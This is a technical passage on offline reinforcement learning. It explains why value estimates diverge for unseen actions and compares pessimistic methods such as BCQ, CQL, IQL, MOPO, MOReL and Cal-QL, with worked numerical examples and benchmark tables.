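The most effective remedy was to let the passive agent play some games itself. The gap shrank substantially when these games made up 10% to 20% of its training data, and disappeared at 50%. The same error can help an online agent, because an inflated estimate leads it to try a neglected action, and the outcome either shows that the action is good or corrects the estimate. Gulcehre and colleagues write that an offline agent can instead become "increasingly deluded" because it gets no such evidence.

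### Why estimates can grow without limit

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain how an error can grow with every update. When training raises the estimate for a recorded pair x, it also raises the estimate for the next pair x*, which is part of the target. In terms of the neural tangent kernel K, which measures how far a training step on one input moves the output for another, the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it if

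γ K(x*, x) > K(x, x)

Even a two-weight network, f(x) = wx + b, can overvalue actions it never saw. Let x be the size of an action, which can be at most 3. Suppose the data contain only an action of size 1, which earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, repeating that action forever is worth 10.

Both weights start at 0, so the first target is 1. With a step size of 0.25, the first update raises the estimate for the recorded action to 0.5 and the estimate for the unseen action of size 3 to 1. The unseen action now looks best, so the target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The gap between the target and the recorded action's estimate grows from 1 to 1.4, and by another 40% with each further update. After ten updates, the estimate for the recorded action is about 35 and the target is about 64.

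The unseen action doesn't have to be extreme. In this example, the estimates diverge whenever the largest allowed action is above 1.22. With a limit of 1.2, they converge to 100 instead of 10.

Yue and colleagues measured the same condition across whole datasets for simulated robots, and it reliably indicated which training runs would diverge. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and training did break down there. Higher discount factors made divergence more likely. The chosen actions also drifted to the edge of the allowed range. Most practical systems slow this feedback by computing targets with a slowly updated copy of the network, which Yue and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

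### Inside and outside the recorded actions

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* separates unseen actions by whether they lie inside the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the actions recorded in a state. If a motor accepts forces from −1 to 1 and the recorded forces are −0.2 and 0.6, a force of 0.3 lies inside the hull and one of 0.9 lies outside.

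Inside the hull, the network has data on both sides of the unseen action. Outside it, a ReLU network tends to extend the trend at the edge in a straight line. If the estimated value rises from 5 at −0.2 to 7 at 0.6, extending the line gives 8 at the limit of 1, so the agent chooses the largest force available. This fits the earlier finding that the highest-valued actions for simulated robots were close to the largest possible size. The largest force is sometimes the right choice.

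When a robot has many joints, the hull of the recorded actions usually covers a small part of the possible actions. If the recorded actions span 80% of the range for each of eight joints, their hull contains at most 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of all possible actions. The estimated value needs to rise along only one of the eight directions for the agent to choose an action outside the hull.

An action can be an average of recorded actions and still be dangerous. If the data show cars steering left or right around a tree, averaging the two gives driving straight into it. A network that interpolates between the two good outcomes will overrate that action.

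### Layer normalization and larger rewards

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give a short proof that layer normalization limits every Q-value. If the last layer multiplies a vector of features h by weights w, then

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h‖

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Normalization limits the length of h for any input, so even an absurd action can't get an estimate above a limit that w sets. Yue and colleagues found a second benefit. In a plain network, a small change at one point moved the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as far. With layer normalization, the effect of an update faded with distance.

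Layer normalization helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues trained agents on a random 1% of the steps in nine robot datasets and added up their scores. Layer normalization raised the total from 50 to 300 for CQL, an algorithm that lowers the values of unseen actions, and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which keeps the agent close to the recorded actions. Despite these precautions, both algorithms' value estimates had diverged without layer normalization. On the full datasets, it made little difference.

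But limiting all the values doesn't make those of unseen actions lower than those of recorded ones. Even with layer normalization, the highest-valued actions for the simulated robots stayed near the maximum size. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* therefore combines layer normalization with larger rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, though adding a constant can.

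The argument for larger rewards is that they give the network larger targets. Its outputs start near 0 and normalization holds its internal signals to a fixed size, so it must distinguish more finely between inputs to reach those targets. An update for a recorded action then has less effect on actions outside the hull, so their estimates stay closer to 0 and look poor if the recorded values are positive. By the same reasoning, if every reward were negative, estimates near 0 would make unseen actions look attractive.

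In a small experiment, researchers trained networks to predict a constant times the distance from a center point, using only points within 0.5 of that center. Layer normalization reduced the outputs farther out, as intended, and raising the constant from 1 to 100 made them much lower relative to those in the training region. The true function keeps rising there, so these lower outputs are wrong, but they may still be better for an offline agent, which can't check whether a rising trend continues.

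The full method, PARS, also trains the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed limits, so that the estimates slope downward past the data. It builds on TD3+BC. The table gives average scores on the D4RL benchmark's own scale:

| Datasets | TD3+BC | Best earlier method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes for a four-legged robot | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
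| 8 tasks for a robot hand | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| 12 datasets for running and hopping robots | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the agent must plan far ahead for a single reward, and small for the running and hopping robots. PARS also uses several critics and trains the offline policy on the lowest of their estimates, so the scores don't isolate the effect of larger rewards.

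A more direct test added only layer normalization and larger rewards to an algorithm called IQL. Its scores rose from 66.5 to 83.0 in a small maze, from 45.4 to 60.4 in a large one and from 13.3 to 36.6 in a very large one. IQL never uses unseen actions in its updates, so at least part of this improvement probably comes from better estimates for recorded actions.

### The same error during exploration

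Agents that collect their own data correct these errors only after making them, and the delay can be harmful. Ball and colleagues trained agents on equal parts of old data and the agents' own new experience, the same mixture that closed the gap in the Atari experiments. On some harder robot tasks, the values still diverged until the team added layer normalization.

In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) found extrapolation error in agents that learned only from their own experience. They gave the critic a learned summary of each state and action as extra input to help it predict values. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, returns generally rose during training but sometimes dropped sharply, and the drops coincided with jumps in the estimated values. Reducing the number of inputs that depended on the action could make the estimates more stable. The researchers suspect that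 a larger action input gives the critic more opportunity to extrapolate wrongly.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way values can inflate online, in networks with a separate output for each action. When an action earns a reward, training raises its value in that state and also in the next one, because the two usually look similar. That action then tends to have the highest value in the next state too, which raises the target for the first state. If the agent keeps replaying this one step, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that the agent can earn only once could appear to be worth 100.

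Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions. In batches of 32 recorded steps, they counted how often the highest-valued next action was the one the agent had just taken. Chance alone would give about two matches per batch, and the counts were consistently higher. The evidence is suggestive at best, because moving in the same direction for several frames is often good play.

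An online agent can correct the value of an overrated action by trying it, so it needs protection from the error only until then. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues therefore record the lowest and highest values the critic gives to state-action pairs in the agent's experience, and clip the next action's value to that range when computing a target. This stabilized the value estimates on the Ant task without reducing the critic's inputs.

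## Pessimistic defaults: assuming the worst about actions outside the data

An offline agent can't correct an inflated estimate by trying the action, so designers usually bias its estimates low on purpose. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty that grows as the data get scarcer. If an action has n recorded rewards, the typical error of their average is proportional to 1/√n, so a natural penalty is w/√n, where the designer chooses the weight w.

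| Action | Times recorded | Average reward | Average − 2/√n | Average − 5/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Y | 100 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Z | 2,500 | 5.7 | 5.66 | 5.6 |

An agent that goes by the plain average picks X. With a weight of 2 it picks Y, and with a weight of 5 it picks Z. The choice changes at weights of 1.25 and 3.75.

X's lead could easily be luck, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Suppose every action has a true value of 0 and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. An action recorded once has an average above 1 about 16% of the time, while an action recorded 10,000 times almost always averages within 0.03 of zero. The action with the highest average therefore tends to be one with few records.

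The penalty is the exploration bonus from optimistic methods, subtracted instead of added. For an action with no records, the penalty is infinite, so the value falls to whatever floor the designer has set. In the algorithm of Jin, Yang and Wang, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no value may go below 0, so when values are stored in a table, an unrecorded action gets the lowest possible total reward.

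Where counts don't work, designers have found several other ways to be pessimistic.

### Choosing only among actions like the recorded ones

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues first describe a tabular version, which is Q-learning except that the maximum in the update covers only actions recorded in the next state. The value of an unrecorded action never enters a target, so its starting value doesn't affect learning.

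They prove that this version finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. They assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the data don't break off in the middle of an episode. From any recorded state, the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. It can be better, because it can join the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another.

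When actions are motor forces, almost none recurs exactly, so the full method looks for similar actions:

1. A generative network learns to produce actions like those recorded in a given state, and proposes several.
2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most a small amount Φ, toward a higher estimated value.
3. The agent takes the candidate with the highest Q-value.

The agent simply imitates the data when there is one proposal and Φ is zero, and it does ordinary Q-learning when there are very many proposals and Φ is as wide as the whole range of actions.

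BCQ also trains two value networks and gives the lower of their estimates more weight in the target. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, two estimates of 7 for an action combine to 7, but estimates of 5 and 9 combine to 6. Disagreement is a rough sign of missing data, so this weighting steers the agent toward states that the data contain.

BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting agent on all three kinds of data where DDPG had failed, although plain imitation did better on pure expert data. Fujimoto and colleagues added a harder test with 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert, while imitation and ordinary deep reinforcement learning did poorly.

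### Lowering the values of actions outside the data

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the agent free to choose any action but changes how the value network learns. In the version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) analyze in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, training minimizes

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

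All the averages are over recorded states. The usual squared error pulls each recorded action's estimate toward its target. Minimizing the average Q of the policy's actions pushes down the estimates for actions the policy currently favors, including those that look good only because of extrapolation. The subtracted average pushes the estimates for recorded actions back up. These two effects cancel for an action that the policy chooses exactly as often as it appears in the data.

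If each episode is a single step and values are stored in a table, the minimum has a simple form:

Q(a) = r(a) − α (π(a)/p(a) − 1)

Here r(a) is the average recorded reward for action a, π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing it, and p(a) is its share of the data. The table uses α = 1 and a policy that strongly favors C, a rarely recorded action.

| Action | Share of data | Average reward | Policy's probability | Value if training only pushes down | CQL value |
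|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 | 20% | 5.78 | 6.78 |
| C | 10% | 7 | 80% | −1 | 0 |

The policy now moves toward A. Its average value was 6.8 according to the recorded rewards, but it is only 1.36 according to CQL.

Kumar and colleagues prove two bounds. If training only pushes estimates down, then with a large enough α every estimate in a recorded state is at or below the true value, with high probability. Once training also pushes up the estimates for recorded actions, this holds only for the policy's average value in each state, so the estimate for a common action can be too high, as A's probably is here. They accept this because the agent needs a cautious estimate only of its policy's value, and the weaker requirement reduces underestimation overall. The proof requires a smaller α as the dataset grows.

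The proof assumes that every action appears in the data. If C had no records, no squared error would stop its value from falling, and in a table the value would fall without limit as long as the policy gave C any probability. In a neural network, the shared weights usually limit the fall.

The usual version of CQL replaces the average over the policy's actions with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum. This term most strongly lowers the values of actions whose current estimates are highest.

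CQL's largest gains came on datasets that mixed an expert's steps with random ones. On one such dataset, for the hopping robot, CQL scored 110.5, while the best of five other methods scored 11.1. Kumar and colleagues also compared the predicted values with the policies' actual returns. CQL's predictions were too low on all three tasks they checked, as intended, while the other methods' predictions tended to be too high.

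But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's scores on two such mixtures fell as the share of random data rose. The formula may explain why. The penalty for a policy that always takes the expert's action is α(1/p − 1), where p is that action's share of the data. The penalty is α when the share is a half, 9α at a tenth and 99α at a hundredth. Adding random data therefore raises the penalty on the expert's action, even though the added data contain no evidence against it.

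### Never asking about unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, needs no default at all while it learns values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum over all actions with an estimate of the best recorded one. They do this with an *expectile*, a kind of lopsided average. A second network, V(s), learns to minimize

|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

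over the recorded actions, where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. An action valued above V therefore gets a weight of τ, and one valued below it gets 1 − τ. With τ at 0.5 the result is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions.

Suppose half the recorded actions in a state are worth 10 and half are worth 0. V is then 5 for a τ of 0.5 and 9 for a τ of 0.9. If only a tenth of the actions are worth 10, V is 5 for a τ of 0.9 and reaches 9.2 only when τ is 0.99. IQL can therefore undervalue a state where good actions are rare.

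Training alternates between fitting V in this way and moving each recorded Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′). A target can be high because an ordinary action happened to lead to a good state, so taking the expectile of the targets directly would overvalue that action. Using a separate network for V allows training to average over these chance outcomes before taking the expectile.

The policy learns by copying recorded actions, each weighted by exp(b(Q(s, a) − V(s))). When b is 3, an action worth 1 more than V counts about 20 times as much as one worth exactly V. Training never requires the value of an unrecorded action. The policy network can still output one, particularly in an unfamiliar state, but it does so by generalizing from good recorded actions, not by searching for high estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, draws the lesson that an offline agent can improve on its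 data without maximizing over actions the data don't support.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine show the benefit of repeated bootstrapping in a U-shaped maze, with data from one perfect run and 99 random ones. A method that learned only the value of the average recorded behavior greatly underestimated states far from the goal, because most runs through them never reached it. IQL with a τ of 0.95 came close to the optimal values.

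They also compared methods on the D4RL benchmark. The table gives average scores for running and hopping robots on nine datasets and for a four-legged robot in six mazes:

| Method | How it treats unrecorded actions | Running and hopping | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Uses no values | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| One-step method | Learns only the value of the recorded behavior | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| TD3+BC | Keeps the policy close to the recorded actions | 75.3 | 27.3 |
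| CQL | Lowers their values | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | Never uses their values | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The running and hopping data include many nearly optimal runs, and all the methods that use values score about the same on them. The data for the larger mazes include few or no good runs, so the agent must piece a route together from parts of poor runs, and the choice of method matters a great deal.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions in a world model

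The methods so far limit which actions an agent can rely on in recorded states. A *world model*, a network that learns to predict the next state, also lets the agent practice in states outside the data. But the agent may find plans that work only because the model is wrong.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every reward in the simulated practice:

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

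where u is an upper limit on the model's error for that step. They prove that a policy's penalized return in the model is never more than its return in the real environment. If rewards have a size of at most Rmax, no value can exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), so a wrong prediction of the next state can distort the return by at most that amount times u, after discounting. A λ of γRmax/(1 − γ) cancels the largest possible distortion at each step.

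The penalty is severe. With Rmax at 1 and γ at 0.99, λ is 99, so a step with an error limit of 0.1 is penalized by 9.9, nearly ten times the largest reward. Because the true error is unknown, Yu, Thomas and colleagues in practice estimate it from the variance the model predicts for its own outputs. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply if that estimate is too low.

MOReL, from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), draws a sharp line instead. A state-action pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the model predicts its outcome to within a chosen error. Every other pair is unknown and leads to a halt state, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ on each step. This is R-MAX's fictitious state turned upside down:

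| | R-MAX | MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| Where an unknown pair leads | A fictitious state with no exit | A halt state with no exit |
| Reward per step there | The maximum | −κ, such as the minimum |
| Value of arriving, with rewards from −1 to 1 and γ at 0.9 | 10 | −10 |
| What the best plan does | Heads for unknown pairs | Avoids them |
| How a pair becomes known | The agent tries it often enough | The dataset already supports accurate predictions for it |

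Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge the link, noting that R-MAX split pairs in this way but did not use the split for pessimism.

The two methods treat a shortcut with two uncertain steps in the middle differently. If MOPO's penalty is 2 for each of those steps, the agent takes the shortcut whenever the shortcut adds more than 4 in reward. In MOReL, the simulated run ends at the first uncertain step, so the agent never gets past it.

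Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model is at most its true value plus a small error. They also limit how much the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy. Apart from errors in the model and the planning, the loss is at most

2Rmax/(1 − γ) × the average of γᵀ

where T is the number of steps before the best policy would first enter unknown territory. With Rmax at 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 181 if that happens after ten steps, which is nearly as large as the widest possible gap of 200. If it happens after 500 steps, the limit is 1.3. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the data cover most of what the best policy would do.

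The MOReL experiments may not have tested this design as described. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the MOReL team's code has no halt state and seems to use a significantly different penalty from the published one.

Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends the episode when the agent reaches an unknown state-action pair, but sets the reward there to 0 instead of a large negative number. Ending an episode with 0 is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect a positive total reward.

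### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

Why should it help to make estimates worse on purpose? Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, answer with a general result about choosing by estimated value. The loss from picking the option with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two quantities:

- for whichever option makes this smallest, how far it falls short of the best option plus how much its estimate is too low
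- the largest overestimate of any option

The first quantity is small if the dataset supports a fair estimate of just one good policy, but the second is small only if no policy is greatly overvalued. With 20 states and ten actions, there are 10²⁰ policies that pick one action per state, and greatly overvaluing just one of them can lead to a bad choice.

An agent that takes its data at face value is therefore safe only if the data are informative about every policy. Even unlimited data from a nearly perfect policy are not enough, because they don't show that other policies are worse. Buckman and colleagues expect this problem to be typical of real tasks, where bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data cover most of them poorly. A policy that the agent overrates will then usually be a bad one.

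Pessimism avoids overestimating any policy's value by accepting a less harmful error, which is underestimating the value of the best policy. Suppose the data determine the value of the best policy to within 1 and the value of some other policy only to within 50. Without a penalty, choosing the policy with the higher estimate can lose up to 1 + 50 = 51 compared with choosing the best policy. Subtracting half of each policy's uncertainty from its estimate lowers this limit to 1.5 + 25 = 26.5, and subtracting all of it lowers the limit to 2.

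For a single choice the argument takes one line. Suppose every average is within its penalty of the truth, and let b be the penalty on the best action. Then

true value of the chosen action ≥ its penalized estimate ≥ the best action's penalized estimate ≥ the best action's true value − 2b

The agent loses at most 2b. In the first table, with a weight of 2, this limit is 0.4 if Y is really the best action and 0.08 if Z is. The penalties on the other actions don't affect the limit.

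Jin, Yang and Wang extend this to tasks with many steps. With high probability, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. The dataset therefore needs only *single-policy coverage*, meaning that it includes the states and actions one good policy would visit. For example, a log with many trips along the best road is enough, even if it has no records of the side streets, and the agent doesn't have to know in advance which road is best.

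If the data cover the best policy's path well and the task has a certain linear structure, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes, so quadrupling the data halves the loss. Jin, Yang and Wang also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the best policy relies on actions missing from the data, the guarantee is weak, but Buckman and colleagues' version still applies to any well-covered policy that performs almost as well.

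These results favor penalties based on uncertainty over penalties for departing from the recorded behavior. Adding many random runs to a dataset of a few expert runs misleads an imitator, but an agent with an uncertainty penalty can still find the expert's route and do about as well as before. Buckman and colleagues also prove that methods that penalize distance from the data may never reach the best policy, even with infinite data. Many practical methods resemble these because distance from the data is easier to measure than uncertainty.

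### When optimism does just as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge the idea that theory singles out pessimism. They study a single choice among k actions, each recorded at least once, by an agent that picks the highest value of

average reward + w/√n

A negative w makes the agent pessimistic, a positive w makes it optimistic, and a w of 0 uses the plain average. They prove that all of these rules are *minimax optimal*, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as w is not too large in either direction, which means that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

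Every rule has a bad case, and the trouble always comes from the action with the fewest records. A pessimistic rule does badly when that action is the best one, and an optimistic rule does badly when it is poor. The worst-case loss is of the order of 1/√n for both, where n is the number of records for that action, even though the optimistic agent will never get to correct its mistakes. Comparing worst cases therefore can't show which rule is better.

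Comparing the rules problem by problem doesn't produce a winner either. Xiao and colleagues prove that any rule that does well on one problem does far worse on some other problem than a rule suited to that other problem, and the ratio between the two losses can be arbitrarily large. For example, if the log covers only the bad actions, an optimistic rule correctly picks one of the others, while a pessimistic rule picks a bad action from the log.

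This doesn't contradict the guarantee of Jin, Yang and Wang. Their limit depends on how well the data cover the best action, so it is small for some problems and large for others. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each action and consider the worst case over all arrangements of rewards, including those where the best action has the fewest records.

They do find reasons to prefer pessimism. One is that the problems that suit optimism are rarer. Suppose m of the k actions have very many records and the rest have one each, with every choice of the m equally likely. Pessimism then has a smaller limit on its loss than optimism with a probability of at least

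1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

That is 50% with two actions, one of them well recorded, but 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well recorded. Optimism needs a log that covers all the bad actions and none of the good ones, while pessimism needs only one good action among the well-recorded ones. In simulations of the actual losses, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best rule also quickly approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

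The actions in real logs are seldom chosen at random. Doctors and drivers mostly do things that work, so good actions are more likely to have many records. Xiao and colleagues simulated this with 100 actions, one of which had far more records than the others. Pessimism did best when that action was the best one, and also when it was the tenth best. Optimism did best when the log had few records of the good actions.

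Their other argument uses a different standard, which divides the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the losses of the other two can be arbitrarily large. This gives designers a reason to choose pessimism if they want an agent to do well whenever the data contain enough information about the best action. The result won't persuade someone who cares equally about problems where that information is missing.

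All of this concerns a single choice. The case for pessimism is probably stronger in a task with many steps, because there are far more policies than actions and bootstrapping adds to overestimates, but Xiao and colleagues do not prove that it is.

### Missed opportunities and sensitive settings

A pessimistic agent gives up any option missing from the data, such as a better corridor that nobody has tried. Yu, Thomas and colleagues designed MOPO partly to reduce this loss, since a robot may need to perform a task that differs from the one in its data. Their agent can take actions outside the data if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

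How much it gives up depends on the penalty weight, and an offline agent can't try several weights to see which policy works best. In the first table, raising the weight from 2 to 5 changed the choice from Y to Z. IQL has no explicit penalty, but it is similarly sensitive to its parameter τ. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine used a τ of 0.9 in the mazes and 0.7 for the running and hopping robots. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced IQL's total score by 16.2%. Leaving out the usual rescaling of rewards, which has nothing to do with pessimism, reduced it by 17.2%.

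Such details have since overturned the ranking in the D4RL table. TD3+BC was the weakest of the three pessimistic methods there, but PARS, a 2025 method built on it, beat the best earlier method in the mazes by a wide margin. Adding only layer normalization and larger rewards also raised IQL's maze scores considerably. Differences between published scores are therefore weak evidence about which form of pessimism is best, unless the methods use the same network design and reward scale.

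### Values too low to build on

Another problem arises when an agent trains on a dataset and then keeps learning in the real environment. While it is offline, only the ranking of its value estimates matters. Once it collects new rewards, the level of those estimates matters too, because the agent compares real returns with estimates that are far too low.

Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 10, but CQL has pushed its estimate down to −20. The agent tries a worse action, worth 2, and the estimate for that action rises toward 2. The worse action now looks much better, so the agent abandons a good policy for a bad one. It recovers only after new experience raises its estimate of the usual action.

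Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Cal-QL* on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place one object while ignoring another. CQL's success rate dropped when online training began, then recovered as the average estimate climbed to a realistic level. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine had seen an extreme case, in which CQL's score in a medium-sized maze fell from 23 to 0 over a million online steps. The drop is not inevitable, since CQL's score rose to 99.4 in both small mazes.

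The remedy changes one term in CQL's loss. Where CQL pushes down the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions, Cal-QL pushes down the average of

max(Q(s, a), V₀(s))

Here V₀(s) is the value of the policy that collected the data, which designers can estimate from the recorded totals without bootstrapping. Once an estimate falls below V₀, the maximum no longer depends on it and the downward push stops. If V₀ is 6 in the example, the estimate for the usual action settles near 6 instead of −20, and the agent no longer prefers the clumsy action worth 2. The agent could still choose an action worth 7 over the one worth 10, but it would then lose 3 instead of 8.

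Nakamoto and colleagues call value estimates *calibrated* when they are below the true value of the learned policy but not below that of a worse policy whose value the designer can measure. Using a neural network doesn't guarantee this in every state, though it held on average over the states in their data. Their method, Cal-QL, did better than the other methods on 9 of 11 tasks that combined offline and online training.

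IQL avoids the sudden drop because it never pushes values down. In the tests by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, its scores rose in all six mazes during online training, from 72 to 95 in the maze where CQL fell to 0. But Nakamoto and colleagues found that IQL improved only slowly on the robot arm. Its policy learns by copying actions in the data, so it can't switch to a new action just because the estimated value is high. This protects the agent offline, but it slows learning once the agent can check its estimates by acting.

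## How pessimistic agents behave when the rewards are wrong or missing

A pessimistic agent can learn good behavior from a dataset in which every reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the true rewards of standard datasets and on three false versions:

- zero for every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step
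- the true reward with its sign reversed

Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, gives the clearest example. Its true reward is 1 for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negated rewards therefore punish it for standing and for moving forward. An agent that learned from them still stayed up for an average of 998 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. An agent that learned from the true rewards with the same algorithm lasted 808 steps, and the recorded episodes averaged 457.

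The recordings in this dataset stop when the robot falls. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to anything outside the data, so it learns to stay where the data continue, which here means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*, though it is a side effect of the low default value rather than a drive to survive.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with a five-by-five grid that contains a key and some lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other step. An episode lasts up to 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there without penalty. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes that take the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes that touch the lava. The lava episodes end when the agent touches the lava, while the key episodes run for all 20 steps.

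An imitator that takes the most common recorded action in each state walks into the lava and scores −1.19. The pessimistic agent uses a version of Jin, Yang and Wang's method that assigns a fixed minimum value to unrecorded actions. It reaches the key and earns the best possible score, 0.92, with the true rewards and with all three false versions.

Suppose the minimum value is −10 and the lava episodes stop at the fifth step. Leaving out the small penalties for rarely recorded actions, the two routes have these values:

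| Rewards in the data | Route to the key | Route to the lava, default −10 | Route to the lava, default 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.92 | −11.04 | −1.04 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 10 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| Negated | −0.92 | −8.96 | 1.04 |

With a default of −10, the key is the better choice in every row. With a default of 0, an agent trained on negated rewards would walk into the lava, and one trained on zero rewards would have no reason to prefer one route over the other.

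The result depends just as much on when the recordings stop. Suppose the episodes that reached the key ended there, while the lava episodes continued for all 20 steps. With true rewards and a default of −10, the route to the key would be worth 0.92 − 10 = −9.08 and the route through the lava −1.19. The agent would choose the lava even though every recorded reward was correct.

### The constrained problem

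Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

maximize V(π; r̃) subject to V(π; c) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, correct or not, and V(π; r̃) is the expected discounted total of r̃ that policy π collects. The cost c(s, a) is 1 if the state-action pair is outside the support of the data and 0 otherwise, so V(π; c) is the expected discounted number of steps the policy takes outside the support. This number can't be negative, so the constraint requires the policy never to leave the support.

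In the theorem, the learner may break the constraint slightly, by at most

δ + κ(δ) + an error that vanishes as the dataset grows

where δ is a tolerance, and κ(δ) is the most extra reward r̃ that a policy could collect by leaving the support by up to δ. A small tolerance requires severe pessimism. If κ never exceeds K, the learner must perform well even if unrecorded steps had rewards as low as −(K/δ + 2). With K at 10 and δ at 0.1, that is −102, although the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1.

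The proof replaces the constraint with a penalty by changing the reward from r̃ to r̃ − λc. If λ is large enough, leaving the data is never worthwhile. The new reward equals r̃ on every recorded step, so it is consistent with the data. A learner that does well under every reward consistent with the data, including rewards that are very low outside the data, must therefore do well under this one.

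Li and colleagues show that this covers nine algorithms, including variants of MOPO and MOReL that also learn the reward. The theorem assumes that some policy can stay within the data indefinitely and that the learner can find it. A learner that uses a neural network may fail to find it.

Copying recorded actions is not enough to satisfy the constraint. The imitator in the grid took a recorded action at every step until it reached the lava, where the data ended. A pessimistic agent avoids this because bootstrapping carries the low value at the end of the data back to earlier steps.

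### When staying in the data is enough

Li and colleagues define *positive data bias* to measure how good the policies that satisfy the constraint are. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if, whichever of those rewards it contains, every solution to the constrained problem has a true value within ε of the best policy's. For approximate solutions, the allowed gap grows in proportion to the approximation error. If the data cover what the best policy does, a pessimistic learner can therefore succeed when either the rewards are correct or the bias is strongly positive.

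Expert data have this bias because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Another source is *length bias*, where longer episodes are better. It arises when people stop a recording because a robot has fallen or is making no progress, and it can occur even when the policy that collected the data is poor.

The table shows scores for ATAC, which trains a policy against a critic that searches for low values consistent with the data. The datasets come from D4RL, where an expert scores about 100. Walker is a two-legged robot that can fall, and Cheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. A "training record" contains varied experience from an agent that was still learning.

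| Dataset | Data average | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, untrained policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, training record | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
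| Walker, training record | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
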